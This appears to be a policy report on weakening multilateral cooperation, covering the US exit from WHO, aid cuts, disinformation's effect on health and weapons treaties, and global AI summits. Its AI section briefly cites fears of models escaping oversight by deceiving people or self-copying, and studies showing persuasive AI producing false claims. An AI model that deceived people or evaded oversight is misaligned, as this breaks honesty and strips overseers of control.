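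Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that nationalism is much more common than withdrawal, but this is weaker than their other arguments. Exits are so rare that even if nationalism doubled the chance of one, most nationalist governments would still never leave an international body. The statistical tests are better evidence, though scholars disagree about those too. The tests measure nationalism by the platforms of parties in government and opposition. Critics reply that a leader can be more nationalist than his or her party, and that leaders are critical to withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas answer that legislatures and waiting periods often stop leaders from acting alone, but they accept that a leader's nationalism may matter more in recent American cases.

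The count also gives an exit from the International Tropical Timber Organization the same weight as an exit from WHO, so a steady rate of exits does not mean that the damage is steady.

### Weakening a body without leaving it

A government can do a lot of harm to an international body while remaining a member. *Beyond Exit* (Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum, 2024) found that only a few populist governments had left international institutions. It distinguishes four ways of disengaging, which *Populism, Sanctions and Sovereignty* lists as criticism, extortion, obstruction and exit in applying them to Zimbabwe's departure from the Commonwealth.

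Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) describe a less visible tactic than leaving, in which populist leaders withhold or distort information that international organisations need. This matters particularly for disease, because WHO relies on governments to report outbreaks. China was a member of WHO in 2003, when it kept the organisation's teams out of the province where SARS was spreading.

Other evidence suggests that populists are less hostile to international bodies than they sound. The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* summarises research showing that populist leaders attack these bodies in public but work with them in private. The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* reports that Giorgia Meloni spoke increasingly of partnership after she became Italy's prime minister. It also reports that populist governments tend to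 cut aid given through international bodies while keeping or expanding country-to-country aid, which they can control. Trump's government similarly cut its UN contributions by 87 per cent and signed its own health agreements with dozens of countries, although it cut country-to-country aid too. Nationalism may therefore affect how a government gives aid even when it does not make the government leave international bodies.

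### Why the United States left WHO

Trump signed the order to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. The American health department (HHS) justified the exit in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) by accusing WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from its members. Trump had also complained of "unfairly onerous payments" (DW, 2026). WHO (2026) replied that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe.

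The complaint about money has some basis. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States paid about $111 million a year in compulsory dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. But it could have stopped the voluntary payments, more than four-fifths of the total, without leaving.

The complaint about reform fits the bargaining theory, since a government that wants reforms has a reason to threaten to leave. But in May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., invited other members, in a message to WHO's Assembly, to join the United States in creating "new institutions" (Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*). That sounds more like a plan to replace WHO than to reform it.

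The timing is the strongest evidence that domestic politics mattered. Trump first tried to leave WHO in 2020 over COVID-19, but the United States rescinded its notice before it took effect. The country then remained a member for four years under President Biden, although the same pandemic could still have been given as a reason to leave, and Trump began leaving again on the day he returned to office. US membership of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has followed a similar pattern. The country left under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. This makes the president's politics a likely cause of the WHO exit, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of nationalism from that of Trump's own anger at WHO.

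### What WHO lost and who paid more

WHO started cutting long before the exit took effect, because the American money had already stopped.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base budget for 2026–27 | $5.3 billion proposed in February 2025 | $4.2 billion approved in May 2025 |
| Gap between that budget and expected income | $1.7 billion in May 2025 | $1.06 billion in November 2025 |
| Staff | 9,401 in January 2025 | About 7,000 projected for the end of June 2026 |

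The often-quoted 21 per cent cut to WHO's budget is the difference between the proposed budget and the approved one. WHO also lacked nearly a quarter of the money for the smaller budget, according to GMA Network. Devex's *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026* shows that only 1,282 of the 2,371 expected departures were dismissals and the rest were people retiring or leaving for other reasons, although some reports say that WHO laid off a quarter of its staff.

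The cuts affected work on outbreaks. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026) reports that funding for WHO's emergency fund had fallen by more than 30 per cent by December 2025, five months before the Ebola outbreak came to light. WHO also moved some surveillance operations to Germany and gave up scientific leadership of some clinical trials, such as those for tuberculosis.

In May 2025 the remaining members approved a 20 per cent rise in their dues, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The rise was the second step of a plan they had agreed on earlier, so it was not meant to replace American money. Dues made up about 13 per cent of WHO's income, which was $3.1 billion in 2025. A 20 per cent rise would bring in roughly $80 million a year, only about an eighth of what the United States used to give.

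Dues are more useful to WHO than their size suggests because WHO can decide how to spend them, whereas most donors tie their voluntary gifts to particular projects. Only 8 per cent of the voluntary money that went into WHO's programme budget in 2025 was flexible or assigned to a broad theme. Late payment is common, and 46 members besides the United States did not pay their 2025 dues within the year.

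China now pays the most dues to WHO but is far from a leading voluntary donor, according to AFP's *OMS* (2026). It also has a candidate to lead WHO from 2027, and it co-chairs a task force on reforming global health bodies with Germany (UA.News' *By 2030, health assistance could fall 55% from the pandemic peak*). If Trump's aim was to reduce China's influence over WHO, withdrawing the United States may have increased it. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly because it feared leaving that body to China.

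WHO's leadership calls the organisation "stabilised". Indonesia's health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, who is a candidate to lead WHO, told AFP that the exit was not a total catastrophe because the budget is close to its pre-pandemic level. He wants dues to provide more than half of WHO's income and thinks this would cost each member only tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate is hard to reconcile with WHO's accounts, because reaching even half of its 2025 income would take more than $1 billion a year in extra dues.

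### One country has followed

If a powerful member's exit makes others more likely to leave, WHO should be at risk of losing more members. The best-known precedent is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand.

So far only Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, has followed the United States out of WHO, giving notice two months later, in March 2025. But the UNIDO departures took five years, so WHO could still lose more members.

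It is also unclear whether the United States or Argentina has legally left WHO, whose constitution has no rule for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it first paid what it owed. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) reports that the United States still owes about $280 million, that WHO's officials regard it as a member until it pays, and that it will lose its vote in May 2027 if it has not paid by then. The American government says it has completed the legal process. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage".

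The ambiguity could make it easier to return. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave WHO in 1949 and 1950, it refused to accept their exit and listed them as inactive members. They came back a few years later after paying a fraction of their dues. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the countries that leave an international organisation eventually rejoin it.

Their research is less clear about WHO's long-term prospects. Most organisations survive a withdrawal, and losing an economically powerful member can help if the others unite in response. But an organisation is more likely to collapse when founding members leave, and the United States is both an economically powerful member and a founder of WHO.

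### The order to leave 66 more bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 other international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research. None works mainly on AI or infectious disease, although the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN's register of arms transfers deal with related security problems.

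The US order to leave 66 international bodies is smaller than that number suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the others are forums, funds or offices without member states. One is the United Nations University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's brief and so has an interest in the subject. The United States is keeping its seats in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has the most power. But the list includes the main UN treaty on climate change, so the order matters more than a count of formal organisations would indicate.

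The legal commentary *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) finds the order's practical effect hard to measure because the government was already withdrawing from some of these bodies. The order also requires agencies to stop taking part in and funding UN bodies only "to the extent permitted by law", and a later president could reverse it.

### Britain cut its aid and stayed

Britain's record suggests that aid cuts and departures from international bodies do not have to coincide. It left UNIDO in 2012, the year before its aid reached the target of 0.7 per cent of GNI, and left the European Union in 2020, the last year it met that target. In 2025 it announced its deepest aid cut but stayed in WHO. In May 2026 its representatives told WHO's board they were concerned about a lack of resources for the emergencies programme.

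Staying in an international body lets a government keep sharing information and voting on the rules, although it does not replace lost money. A member can also restore its funding without negotiating a return.

Tight budgets can lead a government to leave an international body. To save money after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN tourism organisation, the tropical timber organisation and the body that oversees world expos. Nationalism is not needed to explain these exits. Losing most bodies that deal with AI or disease would do more harm than losing these three, but a government looking for savings might not see the benefit of a small membership fee until an outbreak.

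### Is cooperation falling overall?

The Global Cooperation Barometer, the best-known attempt to measure cooperation as a whole, shows little overall change. The World Economic Forum (2026) and the consultancy McKinsey produce it from 41 metrics in five areas: trade and capital, technology, climate, health, and peace and security. In the 2026 edition, cooperation rose strongly in climate and technology, stayed about level in trade and health, and fell sharply in peace and security. *Global Cooperation Is Showing Resilience In The Face Of Geopolitical Headwinds* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that cooperation through multilateral bodies declined, while smaller groups of countries, and sometimes companies, kept the overall level up.

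A stable average can hide a serious loss in one area. If technology and climate each gained five points, peace and security lost ten, and the other two areas stayed the same, a simple average would not change, but the gain in technology could not replace an arms control treaty.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) explains that the barometer also combines cooperative actions with their outcomes. Outcomes can improve for reasons other than cooperation. People may live longer because their own country became richer, even if governments share less outbreak data. Companies may trade more technology across borders even if their governments agree on nothing about AI safety. The Forum calls the tool "imperfect and necessarily incomplete" in *About the Global Cooperation Barometer*.

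The latest edition also came out too early to reflect much of what happened to WHO and to aid. The Forum published it on 8 January 2026, one day after Trump ordered the US to leave the 66 bodies and two weeks before the US exit from WHO took effect. The OECD had not yet released its 2025 aid figures.

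## Does disinformation block international agreements?

Disinformation has made some agreements harder to defend in public, but there is little evidence that it has blocked any. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement with no votes against it, despite years of false claims about lockdowns. Few governments backed Russia's claims about biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States made a false claim about new health rules when it rejected them, but it had other reasons and was already leaving WHO.

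### From a false claim to a negotiation

A false claim usually has to pass through four steps to change an agreement:

1. The claim spreads to voters or officials.
2. Enough of them believe it and turn against the agreement.
3. The government's win-set, the range of deals that would pass at home, shrinks.
4. The government demands a different text, changes its vote or refuses to ratify.

A false claim can fail to block an agreement at any of these steps. Millions of people may hear it without believing it, or believe it in a country whose government would have refused the deal anyway. A false claim can also skip steps, since a minister who believes it can change a country's vote even if no voter has heard it.

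A government may also repeat a false claim to justify a decision it has already made. The dates of the claim and the decision help to show which came first.

### The claim that WHO could order lockdowns

The best-known false claim about the Pandemic Agreement is that it would let WHO impose lockdowns and vaccination on countries. In March 2023, Elon Musk tweeted that countries should not "cede authority to WHO". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the idea that the treaty would cede that authority "fake news", according to The Star's *WHO warns of 'fake news' after Musk pandemic treaty tweet* (2023).

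Article 22 of the adopted treaty denies WHO's staff, including the director-general, any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). It specifically mentions lockdowns, vaccination mandates and travel bans. Negotiators probably chose these examples to answer the claim that the treaty would let WHO impose such measures. If so, the claim did change the text, but only by leading negotiators to add a denial.

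WHO's leaders thought disinformation threatened the pandemic treaty talks. *'Lies' and Entrenched Positions Undermine WHO Pandemic Negotiations* (Cullinan, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Tedros asked WHO's board not to let people who spread lies sabotage them. But waning interest and governments' unwillingness to compromise were also blamed at the same briefing. Nina Schwalbe, who founded a public health think tank, considered disinformation the smaller obstacle and told Taylor, in *WHO pandemic treaty*, that there was "a genuine lack of political will". Her view fits the record better, because the treaty was held up by disagreement over how to share pathogens and vaccines, not by the false claims about lockdowns.

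Slovakia is the clearest case of such claims coming close to a government's decision. Its government had appointed Peter Kotlár to review the country's response to COVID-19. bne IntelliNews' *Opposition calls on health minister to resign* describes him as a conspiracy spreader. In May 2025 other governments hoped to adopt the treaty by consensus, but Slovakia unexpectedly called for a vote. TASR's *World Health Assembly Approves Pandemic Agreement, Slovakia Abstains* reports that Prime Minister Robert Fico said the treaty violated national sovereignty and interfered with human rights. He later called it "bad and dangerous".

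Yet Slovakia abstained, after one of Fico's coalition partners pressed him not to vote against the treaty. The treaty still received far more than the 83 votes it needed. Ten other countries abstained, but Third World Network reports that several did so because they had not finished their domestic procedures or because the annex was still missing. Disinformation could matter more once the treaty opens for signature, because many governments will then need their parliaments to ratify it.

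### The American rejection of new health rules

The International Health Regulations are WHO's binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks, and nearly every country has accepted them. In June 2024, governments amended them to add a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would let WHO "order global lockdowns".

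That claim is false. The amended regulations still define WHO's recommendations in an emergency as "non-binding advice". But the worry behind it had some basis in early 2023. WHO's *Proposed amendments and technical recommendations* (2023) shows that two early proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding". An expert committee advised against the deletion, warning that, together with other proposals, it could be understood as making the recommendations compulsory. Governments kept the word, and by July 2025 the final text had been public for more than a year.

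The false claim probably did not cause the American rejection. In an HHS joint statement issued the same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out the government's objections without mentioning lockdowns. Trump's January 2025 order to leave WHO had already declared that the amendments would not bind the United States. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) recounts that the previous administration had helped to start the revision and endorsed the result. The change of president explains the reversal better than a change in officials' beliefs about lockdowns.

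Eleven countries rejected the amendments, but seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, did so only because their parliaments had not yet approved them. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have rejected them for political reasons.

### Objections that do not depend on a falsehood

A simple way to separate sincere objections from false claims is to check them against the agreement's text. The lockdown claim fails this check, but several other objections pass.

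- Consent. Amendments to the regulations take effect automatically in every country that does not reject them within ten months. A country can therefore be bound by rules its parliament never voted on. The usual answer is that rejecting them takes only a short letter, as the United States showed. But a government that supports the amendments may have no wish to send one, even if its parliament would.
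- Pressure. WHO's advice is not binding, but a government that ignores it during an emergency may face criticism at home and abroad. The amendments give the director-general a new and more alarming kind of emergency to declare. People can reasonably disagree about whether this protects countries or pushes them around.
- Political influence. The American statement complains that the amendments do too little about WHO's exposure to pressure, particularly from China. China's obstruction of WHO during SARS gives this some weight. The United States and the European Union had also wanted a stronger way to check that countries follow the rules, and got a committee that can only advise and assist.
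- Free speech. ADF International (2024), a conservative Christian legal group, objected to a draft of the Pandemic Agreement that would have required governments to combat misinformation. The adopted treaty dropped that duty. Its preamble mentions preventing misinformation and disinformation, but Article 16 only asks governments to improve public understanding of science and access to accurate information. The amended health regulations do expect countries to be able to deal with misinformation, and Switzerland, which accepted them, entered a reservation on that point to protect freedom of expression.

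The American statement also wrongly claims that the amendments force countries to adopt digital health documents. Countries can still issue health documents in other forms (WHO, 2025).

Because of the free speech objection, a treaty clause against disinformation can itself become a reason to reject the treaty. Dismissing all critics as liars also does harm. Someone who is told he is spreading fake news when he has a reasonable complaint about parliamentary approval has less reason to trust WHO the next time it corrects a real falsehood.

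### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

For about a decade before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding illegal biological work there. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia escalated this low-level campaign after the invasion, using documents it said it had found in captured laboratories.

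The campaign relied on the fact that the American defence department funded Ukrainian laboratories. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) begins with the 2005 agreement behind that work. The agreement was meant to keep dangerous pathogens and knowledge from spreading, a purpose the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) allows. Much of the work was the kind of laboratory support that helps countries detect outbreaks.

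Russia raised the claims in the UN Security Council three times between March and May 2022, according to *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022). In June it requested a formal consultative meeting, the BWC's procedure for settling accusations. Members had used this procedure only once before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests on Cuban fields. The 2022 meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September (BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, *Final report*, 2022).

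Russia persuaded few governments that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty, and no other country formally accused either of them. Eight countries gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many rejected its allegations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. In October Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, but members found its evidence unconvincing and turned the request down, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*.

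SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that disinformation about the war dominated that autumn's UN debate on biological and chemical weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee still adopted its yearly resolution supporting the BWC without a vote, and in December the treaty's members agreed to reopen talks on verification.

The longer-term harm is to the consultative procedure. The meeting's report recorded that members had reached no consensus, and CBW Events notes that Russia repeated its claims in the preparations for that year's review conference. Because the meeting works by consensus, a country that makes a false accusation can stop the others from formally rejecting it, and a country that is rightly accused can block a finding against it.

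This also shows that a government can use a false claim to obstruct an agreement without convincing anyone. In a body that works by consensus, the government only needs a reason to keep objecting. Russia's conduct is better explained by its war and its rivalry with the United States than by a sincere belief that spread through its public.

### False claims about American aid

The closure of USAID removed much of the money that supports cooperation on disease, although it was not a decision about a treaty. False beliefs about aid were common. In KFF's surveys, Americans have guessed on average that foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1 per cent.

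Correcting people's overestimates of US foreign aid changes some of their opinions. When KFF told respondents in 2025 that aid was about 1 per cent of the federal budget, the proportion who thought the United States spent too much on it fell from nearly six in ten to about a third. The survey recorded only what people said moments after hearing the figure.

But American surveys found similar overestimates in the 1990s, and Congress kept funding USAID for decades afterwards. The overestimates alone therefore cannot explain why the agency closed in 2025.

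The most famous falsehood of that year also came too late to have caused the aid freeze. Trump ordered the freeze on 20 January 2025. Eight days later, on 28 January, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, claimed that the government had been about to spend $50 million on condoms for Gaza. The administration never produced evidence for this, and USAID's published records showed no condom shipments to Gaza. The claim may still have made USAID harder to defend in the weeks when the administration was cancelling the agency's programmes.

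### How much can a false claim change people's minds?

Experiments show that propaganda can substantially change readers' opinions. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans either articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns or articles on the same subjects written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the claim being promoted, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read the AI version. The AI articles were also much cheaper to produce.

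Newer systems can also argue with people one at a time. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Conversations were roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a system built to persuade may produce false claims even if it isn't meant to deceive.

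These results do not translate directly into changes in national opinion, because experimenters choose who reads the message. If an article raised agreement by 23 points among its readers, as the original propaganda did, but reached only 2 per cent of voters, national opinion would move by less than half a point. It would move even less if most of those readers already agreed.

Eady and colleagues (2023) found this kind of concentration when they examined what American Twitter users saw from Russian government-backed accounts during the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI could extend the reach of such campaigns, but people would still have to read the messages or talk to the chatbots.

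None of these studies tested whether a false claim changed a negotiator's instructions or a vote on a treaty. This would be hard to test because governments rarely publish their reasons and a claim tends to spread most where politicians already want to oppose the agreement. Small shifts in opinion could still matter in a close parliamentary vote or a referendum. A committed minority could matter more than average opinion if a governing party depends on its votes.

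### The closed American units

The United States has closed several offices that tracked foreign disinformation. The best known was the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that exposed campaigns by Russia, China and other governments. Congress did not renew its authority, and it closed in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. The FBI's task force on foreign influence was disbanded in February 2025, and in April Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center.

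Rubio accused the State Department office of helping to censor Americans. Republicans had complained for years that the Global Engagement Center funded an organisation that rated American news sites, including conservative ones, on their risk of spreading disinformation. The centre's defenders replied that its job was to counter foreign governments and that the grant had paid for work abroad. The complaint was a fair reason to restrict the centre's grants, but a weaker one for ending all government work on foreign disinformation campaigns.

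Closing the offices would have made little difference to the lockdown claim or the stories about USAID, because these spread largely through American politicians and public figures, and the offices had no mandate to correct their own government. The offices mattered more against foreign campaigns, particularly in countries with fewer means of investigating them. In February 2024 the Global Engagement Center exposed a Russian plan to spread false stories in Africa about American health work, beginning with one about an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease.

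Disinformation can do harm without changing any agreement. If people think a foreign-funded clinic is spreading a disease, they may stay away from it, and their government may find it harder to accept help with its laboratories. The European Union's diplomatic service still investigates foreign disinformation, but nobody has measured how much the American closures have reduced such work overall.

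## What has happened to worldwide talks on AI?

Far more countries take part in worldwide talks on AI than in 2023, but the talks now focus more on access to AI and less on preventing disasters. Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and in July 2026 the United Nations opened a forum for all its members. None of these meetings produced a binding rule. The United States turned against the safety agenda in early 2025, within weeks of freezing its foreign aid. By then the talks were already widening beyond safety, and China had not signed the safety texts that other governments signed in Seoul.

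| Meeting | Who signed or took part | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Shared warning about frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Plan to define severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Dozens of countries and the EU | Did not sign | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
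| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Signed | Signed | Voluntary projects to spread AI |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | Seven members and five partner countries | Took part | Not a member or partner | Declaration on children's safety online |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Sent a working-level official | Took part | Discussion only |

### A shared warning at Bletchley

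Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that many of the risks cross borders and that governments would deal with them best by cooperating.

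The declaration did not commit any government to a specific action. Signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, and they accepted that those policies might differ.

Practical work on testing began on the second day, in a smaller group that did not include China. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to discuss safety tests, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The British government also told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

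### The plan that Seoul left unfinished

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to producing a rule. Its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model could give real help to a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

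A threshold of this kind would have given governments a point at which to act, which the Bletchley text did not. But China, one of the few countries whose companies could cross it, did not sign in Seoul. Its absence may not have been a protest, since Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. Governments had almost nine months to work on them, and for about eight of those months the US president supported the effort. The change of administration therefore cannot explain all of the failure.

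### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. All EU governments had approved it in advance as a non-binding text, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Countries including China, France and India signed it. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry, and argued that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). In a warning about China, he told other countries that partnering with authoritarian states for cheap technology meant handing over control of their information infrastructure, according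 to DW.

The British government said it refused to sign because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords five months later, gave much the same explanation. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

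### Why almost everyone could sign in Delhi

The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel among the endorsers of its declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

Governments that agree on little else could sign the declaration because it required almost nothing of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text. It also omits biological weapons, which the ministers in Seoul had named. The signatories only took note of most of the projects, such as a charter for spreading access to AI and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and good practice.

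Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, called the summit's result "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build binding ones on them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

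*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from Brookings, an American think tank, describes the event as more a trade show than a policy conference. It interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. This is compatible with Kak's view, since a text with no obligations suits a government that does not want any. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

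### The summer of 2026

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. They invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch, a first for a G7 summit, along with leaders from India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. Their clearest result on AI was a promise to coordinate measures to protect children, including against AI-generated abuse images. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the leaders' texts omitted the G7's own Hiroshima process, under which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. Officials had updated the process only a month earlier.

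The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 UN members. Before it, 118 countries had been outside the other international initiatives, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The General Assembly designed the dialogue for exchanging views, not negotiating treaties. Camelli and de Mooij, of a research centre at New York University, had hoped it would lead towards a common framework for testing frontier models. Participants in a Brookings workshop disagreed about the value of the July session. Some saw the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talk abstract and the next steps unclear. The dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

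Before the session, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to building capacity, meaning the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. The summits' move away from safety therefore reflects what many governments want, as well as American pressure.

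The session also received the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all the UN's regions. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That may make the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also leaves governments free to ignore them.

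### The institutes that still work together

Britain's AI safety institute was the first of several. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work on safety science. The ministers in Seoul said such institutes would share good practice and the data they use to evaluate models, and would work on common guidelines for testing. The institutes planned to meet in San Francisco later that year, and South Korea promised to set up its own, according to the Korea Economic Institute.

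Common methods matter because two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions just by asking it different questions. If they use similar tests, a government can rely on a result from abroad without repeating the work. But the network only produces evidence. Its members did not promise to act on a bad result, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but the centre has kept much of the institute's technical work. As of March 2026 it still convened the international network, according to Brookings. It also still tests models, and in May it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

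The centre's role is less secure than this suggests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this access will be used in the centre's evaluations. If it is not, the centre may learn less about new models and have less to share with other countries.

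China did not sign the Seoul statement on safety science. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. Governments may end up with two sets of tests, which would make it harder for either side to trust the other's results.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and led the American delegation in Delhi, gave the fullest account of it. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) he declared, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He made four main arguments:

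- Governance should be local, because it has to serve the needs of particular people.
- A focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.
- Central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.
- Fear could leave AI's benefits unrealised, as he thinks it did with nuclear power.

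Kratsios supports some regulation. He wants Congress to pass a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property, and he prefers rules for particular uses of AI. He offered other countries American chips and models that they could run within their own borders, with loans to help pay for them. In June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than to build every component at home, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at the same meeting.

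Trump repeated the message on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of super intelligence, his term for AI, and would not allow it. According to Interfax-Ukraine's longer account, he also acknowledged that the technology has some bad elements, which governments must manage very carefully.

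The American case is strongest on access. Many governments rank capacity above safety, and a worldwide regulator might well move too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. But local rules cannot protect a country from a dangerous system built elsewhere, the problem the Bletchley signatories identified. The offer of independence through American technology also has a weakness, because access depends on the US government. After it held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many countries in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

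### China, the EU, India and Britain

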